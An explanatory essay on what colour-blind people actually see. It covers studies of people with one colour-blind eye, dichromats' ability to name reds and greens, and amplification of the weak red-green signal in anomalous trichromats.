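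Johannes von Kries's 1919 subject was a man with one deuteranomalous eye. The man's results fit Judd's account on wavelengths (573 nm, and 464 to 480 nm) but not on which colours had faded. Green and yellow had faded most, then red, then blue. Judd assumed that the colours weakened in anomalous trichromacy are missing in dichromacy. Broackes points out that, on this assumption, this case would suggest that dichromats see red and blue.

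The case Louise Sloan and Lorraine Wollach described in 1948 looks like stronger support because the man's right eye was properly deuteranopic. His matching hues had dominant wavelengths of 575 and 478 nm with coloured papers, and 584 and 452 nm with spectral lights. Judd suggested that extra yellow pigment in both eyes might explain the difference. Broackes objects that the reported tests used only four blues, three yellows, three bluish greens and three purples, all papers of modest saturation under a dim bluish lamp. Because the tests included no vivid red or green, they could show which yellow and which blue the man saw, but not whether he saw any other hue. Sloan and Wollach did have the man's own statement that he saw only blues and yellows in the spectrum.

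### Graham and Hsia's subject

In the late 1950s Clarence Graham and Yun Hsia at Columbia University studied a woman they called AHC, who became the best-known case of one-eyed colour-blindness. Her results agreed well with Judd's. With her colour-blind eye, she saw wavelengths longer than 502 nm as a yellow that matched light of about 570 nm in her other eye. Shorter wavelengths looked blue and matched about 470 nm, and light at 502 nm looked colourless.

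Graham and Hsia classed the eye as deuteranopic, but MacLeod and Lennie, in *Red-Green Blindness Confined to One Eye* (1976), used the Columbia group's own measurements to argue that it was not. AHC could tell apart neighbouring wavelengths in the red and in the violet, which no known deuteranope can do. She also needed 12 units of blue light for each unit of red to match light of 490 nm, and 5 to match 500 nm. Ordinary deuteranopes measured in 1935 needed 5 units of red for each unit of blue at 490 nm and 15 at 500 nm, so AHC used at least 60 times as much blue relative to red. No one had commented on the difference because the Columbia group had rescaled her results to agree with the deuteranopes' at 494 nm.

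Her confusion lines did not meet at a single point, although a dichromat's should. She also confused violet light of 410 nm with light of 500 nm, which is close to her neutral point, so violet must have looked nearly white to her. To a deuteranope, violet is the colour that looks least like white.

Even the neutral point is doubtful. White light is a mixture of all wavelengths, so the red and blue needed to match it should equal the sum of the amounts needed to match its parts. AHC's amounts add up to more than four units of red for each unit of blue, but she needed only 0.8 units of red per unit of blue to match 510 nm. White should therefore have matched a wavelength longer than 510 nm, not 502 nm. AHC may well have seen yellow and blue with that eye, but if she was not a deuteranope, her results cannot show what deuteranopes see.

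### RH, who saw orange and greenish blue

MacLeod and Lennie counted only four people with one dichromatic eye in the literature, and only Sloan and Wollach's subject was clearly a deuteranope. MacLeod and Lennie added RH, a 21-year-old student. His left eye was deuteranomalous, though with it he could tell neighbouring wavelengths apart as well as someone with normal colour vision. With his right eye he could not distinguish any wavelengths longer than 530 nm, and he accepted either pure red or pure green light as a match for yellow.

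The experimenters showed a test light to RH's right eye and an adjustable light to his left. He saw one patch above the other and did not know which eye was seeing which. The adjustable light was clearly too red or too green at first, and the experimenters changed its wavelength by about 1 nm a second. They noted where the patches began to look alike and where they began to differ again, and used the midpoint between these two points to start the next trial. The midpoints soon settled, wherever the first trial had begun.

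Green, yellow-green, yellow and red lights shown to RH's right eye all matched an orange of about 610 nm, with averages between 608.9 and 610.7 nm. Violet matched 473 nm and blue matched 474 nm. MacLeod and Lennie also asked him to find the lights that looked neither reddish nor greenish to his left eye, and he chose a yellow of 589 nm and a blue of 466 nm. His matches were redder than this pure yellow and greener than this pure blue, and he described them as a reddish yellow or orange and a definitely greenish blue.

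This result contradicts the standard reduction view, at least for RH. It also does not fit an idea Byrne and Hilbert considered, that a deuteranope's red-green channel might be stuck on the red side, since both of RH's hues would then have been reddish. Instead, one was reddish and the other greenish, as though the one difference his right eye could detect affected both of his opponent channels. The result is still consistent with other forms of the reduction view, because trichromats also see orange and greenish blue.

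RH was surprised to learn that his eyes differed. When he took the Ishihara test, in which people read figures made of coloured dots, he gave the same answers with both eyes open as with the left eye alone. Closing his right eye made the figures easier to read. The subjects of von Hippel, von Kries, Sloan and Wollach, and Graham and Hsia had also been unaware that their eyes differed. RH's mother had noticed slight differences between her eyes, though her colour vision was normal in both. So a person can live for years with very different colour vision in each eye without noticing, and failing to notice a difference in one's experiences is poor evidence that there is none.

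### Alpern's tritanope and Wendy Chapman

The standard reduction view implies that tritanopes, who lack the yellow-blue signal, see red and green. But vision scientists usually say that tritanopes see reddish and bluish hues, based on evidence from people with one tritanopic eye. Mathew Alpern and colleagues published a detailed study of one such person in 1983. According to Byrne and Hilbert, neither this person nor the one Graham's group studied earlier fits any simple version of the reduction view. Both had acquired the defect, and there is no well-described case of someone born with it in one eye. Byrne and Hilbert put little weight on so few cases. They add that both people used ordinary colour words to describe what they saw with the tritanopic eye and accepted matches between the eyes, which favours some form of reduction.

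In 2016 an eye doctor told Jay Neitz, a vision scientist at the University of Washington, about Wendy Chapman, a retired schoolteacher. UW Medicine, the university's health organisation, tells her story in a fundraising article. Chapman had discovered that her eyes saw colours differently in a college zoology class, when a microscope slide looked pink to one eye and blue to the other. Microscopes are among the few things people look through with one eye, which may be why she noticed the difference and RH did not.

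Neitz gave her a series of tests and describes her as the first documented person with inherited red-green colour-blindness in one eye and normal colour vision in the other. When she covers her normal eye, things that are usually red or green look grey, oranges look yellow, and magenta and purple look blue. The standard reduction view predicts this, and the change from magenta to blue recalls Dalton's geranium. Her case would be the best evidence for that view if it came with measurements, but the article gives no wavelengths, no matches between the eyes and no neutral point, and Neitz does not seem to have published a scientific paper about her. Without these details, it is impossible to tell whether her yellow is a pure yellow or RH's orange, or whether she looked at any large, vivid reds.

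### From one eye to two

The argument from these people to ordinary dichromats runs as follows:

1. Lights that the person sees with the colour-blind eye match certain yellow and blue lights seen with the other eye.
2. The other eye is normal, so those yellow and blue lights look to this person as they look to trichromats.
3. When lights match across the eyes, the two experiences are the same.
4. The colour-blind eye has the inherited defect that ordinary dichromats have in both eyes.
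5. A brain that grew up with one trichromatic eye handles signals from the colour-blind eye as an ordinary dichromat's brain does.
6. So ordinary dichromats see yellow and blue.

RH's matches already count against the first step, and every other step has its own difficulty.

**Is the other eye normal?** MacLeod and Lennie noticed that all the male subjects they cited had a mild red-green defect in the "good" eye. A matching wavelength identifies the light a person chose, but how that light looked depends on the eye that saw it. RH's matching light was 474 nm. Most people would call that a nearly pure blue, since Byrne and Hilbert put unique blue at about 475 nm for ordinary trichromats. For RH's left eye, though, pure blue was at 466 nm, and 474 nm looked greenish. Someone who knew only the wavelength would have counted the match as support for the standard view. Chapman would avoid this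 problem if her second eye is as normal as Neitz says.

**Is the defect the inherited kind?** A man has only one X chromosome, so it is puzzling that his two eyes should differ. To explain RH's case, MacLeod and Lennie favour a mutation, either in his mother's egg cell or early in his development as an embryo, that left his eyes with different versions of a gene. Such mutations are rare, but a defect confined to one eye can be inherited, since von Kries's subject had a deuteranomalous daughter. RH's condition also did not resemble a disease. It did not change during eight months of testing, and his colour-blind eye had excellent acuity, whereas acquired red-green blindness may reduce acuity to a sixth or a tenth of normal.

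Women could also become colour-blind in one eye because each cell in a woman's body uses only one of her two X chromosomes. If one X carried a faulty colour-vision gene and all the relevant cells in one eye happened to use that X, that eye alone would be colour-blind. MacLeod and Lennie doubted that this was the general explanation, since most of the known cases were men, but it could apply to AHC. Neitz guesses that Chapman has a mutation in the stretch of DNA that controls whether cones make one of the pigments. She has given him genetic samples, but his guess is still unconfirmed.

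People may accept a match between colours that are merely similar, so a match may not show that two experiences are the same. Byrne and Hilbert use this point to defend their revised view, on which a dichromat sees yellowishness but not unique yellow. If the two are alike in some obvious way, a person with one colour-blind eye might match them, and would call both "yellow" for want of a better word. This reply fits RH less well than the other subjects, because he judged matches strictly. He refused every pure spectral light as a match for the blue-green test light, and every mixture of 474 and 610 nm. He accepted a mixture only when he could also change the wavelength of its bluer light, to 482 nm.

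Light can look the same to both eyes without producing equal signals in their cones. MacLeod and Lennie argue for this from the case of RH. Light of 474 nm looked the same to both of his eyes, and so did light of 610 nm. If each light had produced equal cone signals in both eyes, any mixture of the two would also have looked the same to both. But the mixtures looked greener to his right eye than to his left.

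The other argument is based on people who see yellow and blue with their colour-blind eye. For them, a particular yellow and a particular blue each look the same to both eyes, and the brightness of these two colours can be adjusted until they affect the L cones equally.

- In a deuteranopic eye, the cones that should contain M pigment contain L pigment, so the two lights affect those cones equally too.
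- Suppose that a match between the eyes means equal cone signals. Then the two lights must also affect the L cones equally, and the M cones equally, in the trichromatic eye.
- Only the S cones would then tell the yellow from the blue, so a tritanope, who has no S cones, should confuse them.
- Tritanopes do not. They confuse spectral blue with blue-green or violet, and never with yellow.

MacLeod and Lennie conclude that the nerve pathway from the colour-blind eye must work differently from the pathway from the other eye. The matches are still evidence about experience. If anything, this difference shows that they reflect what happens after the cones. But it undermines the simple picture of dichromatic vision as trichromatic vision with one signal removed. MacLeod and Lennie expect ordinary dichromats to have the same altered pathway in both eyes, if their condition has the same genetic origin.

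The brain of a person with one colour-blind eye has received signals from three types of cone since birth, through the other eye, whereas an ordinary dichromat's brain never has. Byrne and Hilbert think that such a person's brain may represent every colour in the trichromatic way, with both a red-green and a yellow-blue value, whichever eye the signals come from. Some lights would then look unique yellow through the colour-blind eye, but might look merely yellowish to an ordinary dichromat. Years of combining signals from both eyes might also make the brain process the good eye's signals unusually. Alpern and colleagues used differences of this kind to explain why their tritanope did not fit the standard view.

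Experiments on adults give little sign that colour pathways change easily. For days, one of the two experimenters who tested RH wore goggles that let only red light into the left eye. Once the goggles came off, colour matches between the two eyes became stable and accurate again within about three minutes. In an earlier experiment, a person who wore red and green filters over one eye for more than a month ended up with a small difference between the eyes. We can infer little from either result about a brain that develops from infancy with a colour-blind eye, and nobody has directly compared the colour pathways of people who are dichromatic in one eye with those of ordinary dichromats.

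Supporters of the alien view can therefore explain these people's matches by saying that a dichromatic eye produces familiar hues when it is connected to a trichromat's brain, and unfamiliar ones when the brain has only ever received dichromatic signals. But they need an independent reason to believe this. The reduction view explains the matches without supposing that the same cone signals lead to different hues in different brains, so the one-eyed cases modestly favour it. These cases give much less support to the claim that the two hues are exactly yellow and blue.

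## Dichromats who can name red and green

The reduction view and the alien view agree that red-green dichromats do not see red or green. But many dichromats who confuse red, yellow and green lights in a small patch can tell them apart in a large one, and they name the colours of painted surfaces better than we would predict from their cones. Vision scientists have known this for more than a century. They disagree about whether these people see red and green or infer from other clues which things are red and which are green.

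### Small patches and large ones

The standard test for dichromacy uses an anomaloscope, which Wilibald Nagel invented. The viewer looks at a small disc of light, half of it yellow (589 nm) and the other half a mixture of red (670 nm) and green (546 nm). Trichromats accept only a narrow range of mixtures as a match for the yellow, while dichromats accept every mixture from pure red to pure green, as long as they can adjust the brightness of the yellow.

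Nagel, a deuteranope, wrote in 1905 that he could not match a vivid red with any green or brown if the coloured area was at least 10 degrees across, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length. By 1910 he had tested 30 more dichromats with areas of half a square metre or more, seen from less than a metre away. All of them recognised red, even when it was pale. Broackes complains that Judd listed these articles in his 1948 survey but never mentioned their findings about red.

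Nagel also found that after he had worn red filters for half an hour, large red things looked brown, yellow, grey or blue to him for about a minute, as they normally did only at the centre of his vision. Red looked normal again after about five minutes. He remarked that this was how dichromats were supposed to see the world, and that he had never seen it that way before. If he had merely been judging things to be red from what he knew about them, the filters should have made no difference, because they did not change what he knew. But they could have upset some visual cue that his judgement relied on.

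Later experiments confirmed the effect of size. In 1977 Vivianne Smith and Joel Pokorny found that dichromats who accepted the anomaloscope match in a 1-degree patch rejected it at 8 degrees, the size of an 8 cm circle seen from 60 cm. In 1968 Heinz Scheibner and Robert Boynton had found that dichromats could name spectral lights along the red-green dimension with some success. In studies of this kind, dichromats do better when the patch is large and when they see it for several seconds instead of a few hundredths of a second.

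There are two main explanations for dichromats' ability to name red and green. A large patch reaches the rods, which are absent from the centre of the retina and could act as a third type of receptor. Alternatively, many people who pass for dichromats may have a few cones of the "missing" type. To separate these explanations, Boynton and a colleague in 1979 had dichromats look at bright white light for four minutes, which disables the rods for longer than the cones. Five minutes later the participants named large patches only slightly worse than before, which suggested that cones were responsible. In 1987 Boynton and Ethan Montag got the opposite result from a protanope who named coloured surfaces. In 1994 Montag switched to the cone explanation, because lighting bright enough to saturate the rods did not make dichromats worse at naming surfaces.

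As Broackes points out, the case for extra cones is mostly an argument by elimination, and rods and cones might both contribute. If the extra cones exist, many people who test as dichromats on the anomaloscope are really trichromats with a very weak third signal. It would be unsurprising if they saw some red, and we could learn little from them about an eye with only two working pigments. GR, a protanope in a 1980 study, accepted any mixture of red and green as a match for yellow, even with a 12-degree field. He may have been a strict dichromat, or he may never have learned to use cues that other dichromats use.

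### Why surfaces are easier than lights

Dichromats can get more information from surfaces than from lights. In an anomaloscope, the experimenter can dim a yellow light until it matches a red one. Surfaces are more restricted, because paint can only reflect the light that falls on it. To a red-green dichromat, no other surface looks as light and as strongly coloured as the best example of yellow, so they can recognise that yellow without any red-green signal.

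Moreira, Lillo and Álvaro (2021), in *"Red-Green" or "Brown-Green" Dichromats?*, measured how well dichromats can identify colours by name. They used data from 17 men who had accepted the full range of mixtures on the anomaloscope. Each man looked at 102 coloured samples and pointed to all the reds, then all the greens, and so on. When the protanopes looked for reds, 58 per cent of their choices were samples that trichromats also called red, and 28 per cent were browns. When they looked for greens, 46 per cent were samples that trichromats called green, and 30 per cent were browns. Fewer than 3 per cent of the choices were greens taken for reds or reds taken for greens. Another 31 dichromats estimated how often they mixed up each pair of colour words, and rated brown with green and blue with purple as the hardest pairs. Moreira and colleagues therefore want to rename the condition "brown-green"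 dichromacy.

They also modelled the naming errors in two ways. A model with no red-green signal accounted for most of the errors but also predicted many that the men did not make. Adding a small residual red-green signal improved the predictions. Other results from the same group support the idea that dichromats have only one dimension of hue. When Moreira and colleagues mapped the colour words by how often the men confused them, they needed only two dimensions, one for light against dark and one for hue. People can evidently use eleven colour words fairly well without a third dimension.

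### "If dark, then red"

The best-known dispute about naming concerns Jameson and Hurvich's 1978 study using the Farnsworth caps. Three protanopes mixed reds with greens when ordering the caps, as protanopes usually do. When then asked to name the colour of each cap, two of the three were as accurate as a trichromat.

Jameson and Hurvich concluded that the protanopes saw only yellow, blue and shades of grey, and inferred the other colours. Long-wavelength light looks dim to protanopes, so a protanope could follow the rule "if dark, then red". Broackes replies that many greens are darker than many reds. Jameson and Hurvich acknowledged that one of the caps was an exception to the rule, but both protanopes still named it correctly.

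This reply defeats the simple rule but not every rule. A protanope could combine lightness with saturation and the difference between yellow and blue, and could learn to do so from a lifetime of correction by other people. The dichromats whom F. H. G. Pitt tested in 1935 seem to have relied on brightness. As Pitt dimmed a green light of 530 nm, they called it yellow, then reddish yellow, then red. He thought they saw the same yellow throughout and changed only the name. Broackes answers that the light may really have looked red to them when it was dim. Nagy, Németh and colleagues' (2014) *Variability and systematic differences in normal, protan, and deutan color naming* reports a similar result for near-monochromatic lights, which should be the hardest to name. Colour-blind people named them better than expected, which the study attributes to cues other than hue.

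Some experimenters came to believe that dichromats see red. Boynton and Scheibner wrote in 1967 that they had to agree with a protanope who told them that "the sensation of red is not unknown to him". But Boynton returned to the standard yellow-and-blue account in his 1979 textbook.

### Recovering red and green from two cone signals

A person with one eye can judge depth by moving their head and comparing two views of the same scene. Similarly, a person with two cone types can compare how the same surface looks in different light. Many scientists have assumed that three dimensions of colour need three types of receptor. Broackes compares this with the idea that a person with one eye cannot see depth, because one retinal image has only two dimensions.

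A protanope's confusion lines apply to lights, and the light a surface sends to the eye changes with the illumination. A red and a green surface that match for a protanope in sunshine may no longer match in the shade, where the illumination is bluer. The red surface receives less of the light it reflects best, so it darkens relative to its surroundings, and the green one becomes lighter.

Broackes calculated this effect for 15 artists' pigments. He multiplied the published reflectance of each pigment at each wavelength by standard spectra for direct sunlight and for skylight without the sun. He then worked out how bright each pigment would be for a protanope, keeping the average brightness of all 15 the same in both lights. Cadmium red and viridian, a bluish green, look almost the same to a protanope in sunlight. In skylight, the viridian was 2.9 per cent brighter than in sunlight and the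 cadmium red 2.3 per cent darker.

Brightness alone is not enough, because blue things also get brighter in skylight and yellow things get darker. The protanope has to allow for this, which is possible because a protanope can see how yellow or blue something is. Broackes's method, restated as one formula, uses two quantities that a protanope could in principle get from looking at a surface twice:

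- y is the surface's position between blue and yellow, with positive values for yellow.
- D is the percentage change in its brightness when the light changes from sunlight to skylight.

The missing position between green and red, r, then follows from

D = −23y − 23r, so r = −(D + 23y) / 23

where positive values of r mean red. The number 23 comes from the pigments at the two ends of the yellow-blue scale. If all the change in cadmium yellow were due to its yellowness, the figure would be 23.7, and the same reasoning for cobalt blue gives 29.4. Broackes chose 23 to leave a little of the change for redness or greenness. For four of the pigments the formula gives:

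| Pigment | y | D | D + 23y | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium red | 0.00 | −2.3 | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| Viridian | −0.01 | +2.9 | +2.7 | −0.12 |
| Cadmium yellow | 0.17 | −4.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Cobalt blue | −0.18 | +5.4 | +1.2 | −0.05 |

The red comes out red, the green comes out green, and the yellow is almost neutral. Cobalt blue comes out too green. Across all 15 pigments, the average error was less than two-thirds of the distance between cadmium red and perylene scarlet, the two most similar pigments on the colour chart.

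For a protanope, turning an object towards a window has the same effect as the sun going in, and a wall that is partly in sunlight shows how it looks in sun and in shade at once. Indoor lighting gives a stronger cue. When the light changed from sunlight to a tungsten bulb, the three red pigments became between 8.5 and 17.9 per cent brighter for a protanope, while two of the three greens darkened and the other brightened by 4 per cent. This might be part of the reason Dalton thought he saw colours better by candlelight.

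The eye also has its own filter, a yellow macular pigment that covers about the central 4 degrees of the retina. Looking straight at something and then slightly to one side of it is much like seeing it first in yellowish light and then in bluish light. In Broackes's calculations this gave a similar but less reliable cue, since some reds came out in the wrong order. The cue might help explain the effect of size, because a patch 1 degree wide lies entirely behind the pigment and a patch 10 degrees wide does not. It would also work for lights, as the Smith and Pokorny result requires, whereas a change of illumination only helps with surfaces.

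Broackes says his calculations show that the information is available, not that anyone uses it. The model has only been tried on 15 pigments, and he offers no theoretical reason for the exact figure of 23. A brain that worked this way would have to notice changes of 2 or 3 per cent in one object's brightness while the light on everything else was changing too. It would also have to know which way the light had changed, and there is some evidence that dichromats can. In *Color constancy for daylight illumination changes in anomalous trichromats and dichromats* (2023), dichromats were as good as trichromats at detecting a shift towards bluer light, though much worse for shifts towards red or green.

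### Seeing red or judging that something is red

Even if dichromats use such cues, they might judge colours correctly without experiencing red. Maxwell thought so in 1855. He gave a colour-blind man, Mr X, a red glass and a green glass, and Mr X could identify doubtful colours with complete certainty by looking through each in turn. Maxwell had spectacles made for Mr X with one red and one green lens. He expected that with practice the comparison would become unconscious, "like a new sense", but that Mr X would never have the sensation of red.

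Broackes points out that the macula and changes of light, unlike a pair of spectacles, have affected a person's vision since birth, and that they provide input to a brain that may be disposed to have three-dimensional colour experience anyway. He is protanomalous himself, and reports that some things look red to him at one time and green at another, such as a leather jacket he saw in a shop window in Salzburg. When this happens, he may carry the object to the window, realise that it is green, and find that it now looks green. Back in the original place it still looks green, but with some effort he can make it look red again.

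Broackes gives two reasons for thinking that the appearance itself changes, not only his opinion of it. A printed word seems to move forward from the page when he sees it as red, and to recede and look paler when he sees it as green. An autumn tree that at first looks unremarkable can suddenly show rich red leaf tips in strong contrast with green centres. These are good reasons to believe that he sees red and green. They are weaker evidence about dichromats, because an anomalous trichromat has some red-green signal and has had vivid experiences of red from things like fire engines. Broackes argues that he is in the same position as a dichromat when a colour is ambiguous, but his brain has a history of such signals and experiences that a dichromat's may lack.

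Broackes proposes several experiments that could separate seeing from judging in dichromats themselves:

- **Rows of colours.** Experimenters would show large samples of equal lightness in three rows, from yellow to red, from yellow to green and from yellow to grey. On the standard reduction view, a deuteranope should see yellow fading to grey in all three. They would ask whether the first row gets redder or just weaker, and which sample is the purest red. They would also ask whether that sample is a strong colour or a weak one. Something that looks like a washed-out yellow cannot also look like a strong red.
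- **Sorting again after naming.** Jameson and Hurvich said that naming the caps did not change how they looked, but gave no particular evidence for this. When Broackes took the test himself, he mixed up reds and greens at first. Under brighter light, and after someone had asked him what colour a cap was, he named the caps almost perfectly and then put them nearly in the right order. If dichromats also changed their order after naming, the similarities that they see between the caps would have changed, which a naming rule would not explain.
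- **Two identical balls.** A dichromat who sees a dark green ball as red takes it to the window, comes to see it as green and brings it back. The experimenter then produces a second ball of the same green. If the first ball looks green and the second red, the appearance depends on what the person has learned about each object. The experimenter could then shuffle the balls to find out what happens when the person no longer knows which is which.

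The rows of colours would be the most informative, because the person can't use the simple lightness rule on equally light colours and the questions are about relations between colours. But a positive result would show only that the person's colour experience has a third dimension, not that red things look the same to that person as to a trichromat.

Broackes guesses that most dichromats see "pretty much what normal perceivers see", though less reliably and with less fine discrimination. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they can tell red from green. It consists mainly of Nagel's reports and a few similar ones, and not all dichromats agree. William Pole, for example, decided in 1859 that he had been wrong for thirty years to think he saw red and green.

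### Interviews with and without EnChroma glasses

In *What is it like to be colour-blind?*, Allen, Quinlan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 men with red-green colour-blindness and one woman who was nearly an achromat, all staff or students at the University of York. Each person first named things that matched certain colours, described a circle of hues and a triangle of reds that faded towards black, white and grey, and sorted coloured papers into piles. Then they put on EnChroma glasses, which block narrow bands of the spectrum and which the manufacturer sells as a way to enhance colour vision. After ten minutes to get used to the glasses, they repeated most of the tasks. The whole session took about an hour.

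Without the glasses, people described the pure red on the hue circle as brown, maroon, crimson or a faded pinkish red, and two saw it as black, at least at first. Only one person put the strong red and strong green papers in the same pile, but four did so with the pale versions. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble with purple, often taking it for blue. In 30 seconds they named an average of 3.8 red things and 4.1 green things, against 6.6 and 7.7 for a comparison group with normal colour vision, and 11 of them named no green thing they could see in the room. One man recognised red because it had "more brown in it", which sounds like inference. Another said that once someone had told him a thing's colour, it looked that colour to him.

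With the glasses on, everyone except the near-achromat said that at least some colours looked stronger. Twelve people saw no new colours. The other five mentioned pinks and purples, such as the pink in their skin or the bluebells outside the department, and nobody reported seeing red or green for the first time. Allen and colleagues take this as a sign that their participants could already see red and green, at least in good conditions. They call this position the common colour view.

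The study cannot show that the common colour view holds for dichromats. Allen and colleagues screened people with the Ishihara test, which does not distinguish dichromats from anomalous trichromats. About three in ten red-green colour-blind men are dichromats, so probably about five of the 16 were. Allen and colleagues also rely on the fact that everyone saw the samples change colour across the triangle of reds. A protanope could see a change there without seeing any red, because strong red looks darker to a protanope than grey does. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether someone's uncertainty about a colour lies in the experience or in the later judgement.

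Other tests of the glasses have been less favourable than the manufacturer's advertising. Nobody in York who failed the Ishihara test passed it with the glasses on, and a 2018 study by Gómez-Robledo and colleagues had the same result. Only one participant in that study thought the surroundings looked better. In *Coloured filters can simulate colour deficiency in normal vision* (2022), six colour-blind people named coloured patches with and without EnChroma filters. They gave the usual name for 37 per cent of patches 1 degree wide and 44 per cent of patches 5 degrees wide, and the filters made no significant difference. A 2020 study did find changes in the colour vision of anomalous trichromats after two weeks of use.

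Any such filter changes the light that reaches the eye, so some pairs of colours that looked alike now look different, and others that looked different now look alike. But a dichromat wearing the filter still gets only two cone signals from each part of the scene. A dichromat could gain extra information by comparing the view with the glasses to the view without them, as Mr X did with Maxwell's coloured glass, but someone who wears them all the time can't make that comparison.

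### Colours and emotions

People with normal colour vision connect red with love and anger, yellow with joy and brown with disgust. If these links came from experiencing the colours, colour-blind people should have different ones. Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues tested this with 64 colour-blind men and 66 men without colour blindness in Switzerland, in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (2021). Each man chose which of 20 emotions he connected with each of 12 colours. Half of the men saw the names of the colours, and the others saw coloured patches.

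The two groups gave very similar answers, with a correlation of 0.82 for words and 0.80 for patches, where 1 would mean identical patterns. The severity of a man's colour-blindness did not predict which associations he made. The study compared strongly colour-blind men with men who had clearly normal vision, so mild cases do not explain the result. Jonauskaite and colleagues conclude that knowing the concept of a colour is enough to produce these associations.

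The colour-blind men could also name the patches almost as well as the other group, so they may have recognised a patch as red and remembered what people say about red. The results show that someone can learn that red goes with anger without the usual experience of red, so sharing such associations is poor evidence that red feels the same to two people.

Purple was the exception, with correlations between the two groups close to zero for both the word (0.07) and the patch (0.09). The men who read the word had no colour in front of them to misidentify, so the difference may come from a lifetime of seeing purples that they often cannot tell from blue. This suggests that language does not account for all the emotions people associate with a colour, but the evidence is thin because no single emotion differed significantly between the groups.

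## Anomalous trichromats: weak signals and normal-looking colours

Most colour-blind people are anomalous trichromats, whose eyes send the brain only a small red-green signal. The question about them is how strong red looks, rather than whether they see it at all, as it was for dichromats. The small signal might make a ripe tomato look a dull, pale red, as it does in most computer simulations of the condition. Or the brain might amplify the signal until the tomato looks about as red as it does to anyone else, which vision scientists call compensation.

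### How small the signal is

The red-green signal is L − M, so its size depends on how differently the two pigments respond to the same light. If their sensitivity curves have the same shape but one is shifted along the spectrum by a small distance d, the difference between them at any wavelength is roughly d times the slope of the curve. The signal is therefore roughly proportional to d. If the peaks lie 6 nm apart instead of 30, the signal shrinks to a fifth of its normal size, and multiplying it by 5 would restore it.

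This rule agrees well with calculations from complete sensitivity curves. *The Limits of Natural and Artificial Compensation in Abnormal Color Vision* gives average peak separations of 23 nm for normal trichromats, 10 nm for protanomalous people and 6 nm for deuteranomalous people. From these, the rule predicts signals of 43 and 26 per cent of normal for the two anomalous groups, and the full curves give 41 and 25 per cent. Restoring the signal therefore requires a gain of about 2.4 in protanomaly and 4 in deuteranomaly. Individuals vary a great deal, and someone whose peaks are only 1 nm apart would need a gain of more than 20.

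In normal vision, lights A and B from the first section produce cone responses of (60, 30, 5) and (35, 30, 5), with red-green signals of 30 and 5. If a deuteranomalous person's M pigment has moved four-fifths of the way towards the L pigment, its responses to these lights are about 54 and 34. The red-green signals are then 6 and 1, but multiplying them by 5 brings them back to 30 and 5.

We might expect some amplification because a nerve cell can respond only within a limited range, and one that always receives weak inputs wastes most of that range unless it becomes more sensitive. Ordinary colour vision already relies on a similar adjustment, because L − M signals are always much smaller than the L + M signals for lightness, yet the world does not look short of colour. In *Suprathreshold contrast response in normal and anomalous trichromats*, Knoblauch, Marsh-Armstrong and Werner (2020)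 credit Donald MacLeod, who had earlier studied RH's colour-blind eye, with the idea that anomalous trichromats spread their weak signal over the full neural range.

### Why amplification does not restore fine discrimination

Nerve signals are noisy, so the same light produces a slightly different signal each time. Suppose the red-green signal varies at random by about 1 unit, and compare light A with a light D that produces normal responses of (58, 30, 5). A normal trichromat's signals are 30 and 28. They differ by twice the noise, so the trichromat will usually see the difference. A deuteranomalous person's signals are 6 and 5.6, which differ by less than half the noise. A gain of 5 raises the difference from 0.4 to 2, but it also raises the noise from 1 to 5, so the person still cannot reliably tell A from D.

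If the noise instead arises after the amplifier, it would stay at 1, and amplification would make the difference visible. Most anomalous trichromats discriminate reds and greens much worse than other people, so either much of the noise arises early or there is little amplification. Tests of fine discrimination alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Researchers therefore compare a person's threshold, the faintest red-green difference they can detect, with how strong clearly visible colours look to them. The threshold indicates how much smaller the person's signal is than normal. Without compensation, the loss should be the same in both measurements.

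### How strong the colours look

In *Compensation for red-green contrast loss in anomalous trichromats* (2014), Boehm, MacLeod and Bosten had people judge how much coloured discs differed in appearance, and used the judgements to compute a map of colours. They compared the length of the map's red-green dimension with each group's thresholds.

*Color perception and compensation in color deficiencies assessed with hue scaling* (Emery, Kuppuswamy Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2021) compared 10 men with anomalous trichromacy with 26 people with normal colour vision. Each person saw 36 colours from around the hue circle and divided each into percentages of red, green, blue and yellow. An evenly balanced orange, for example, would be 50 per cent red and 50 per cent yellow. The researchers used these percentages to estimate the strength of red and green relative to blue and yellow.

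In *Task-dependent contrast gain in anomalous trichromats* (2021), Vanston, Tregillus and colleagues showed seven anomalous and seven normal trichromats a grey striped pattern of fixed contrast and a coloured one. The participants said whether the coloured pattern looked stronger or weaker, until the experimenters found the contrast at which the two looked equal. The participants also pressed a button as fast as they could when a coloured square appeared on one side of the screen.

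The table gives the red-green loss in each experiment. A loss of 2 means that anomalous trichromats responded as if the red-green contrast were half what it was for the normal group.

| Study | Measure of visible colours | Loss at threshold | Loss for visible colours | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues | judged differences | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Emery and colleagues | percentages of hues | 6.2 | 1.5 | 4 |
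| Vanston and colleagues | match to a grey pattern | 6.4 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Vanston and colleagues | reaction time | 6.4 | 10.9 | none |

The first three measures point to substantial but incomplete compensation, but not all of them measure vividness. In Emery and colleagues' task, a pale pink and a fire-engine red could both count as 100 per cent red, so the results show only how much red or green people see relative to blue or yellow in mixed colours. One man in that study never used "red" for any of the 36 colours, so the group average does not describe everyone.

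In *Plasticity in perception*, Isherwood, Joyce and colleagues (2020) raise another possible reading of all these judgements. People may learn to describe colours on the same scale as everyone else, even if they see them very differently. A man who has never seen a stronger red than a fire engine's might call that red intense, however faint it looks to him.

Knoblauch and colleagues tried to reduce the role of words. Their 27 participants, nine in each of three groups, saw three striped patterns at a time and said which of the lower two was closer in contrast to the upper one. The researchers used thousands of these choices to plot how quickly apparent contrast grew as physical contrast increased. For anomalous trichromats, the red-green curve rose more steeply than normal and levelled off at a lower ceiling. The steep rise suggests amplification. The lower ceiling is harder to interpret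 because the scale's unit was the noise in a person's own judgements, so either paler colours or noisier judgements would lower it.

### Amplification in the brain

Tregillus, Isherwood and colleagues (2021), in *Color Compensation in Anomalous Trichromats Assessed with fMRI*, used brain imaging to look for the amplifier. In two experiments, they scanned seven anomalous and seven normal trichromats while red-green and blue-yellow patterns appeared at four contrasts. Eight of the 14 took part in both. The anomalous participants' red-green thresholds were 7.3 times normal.

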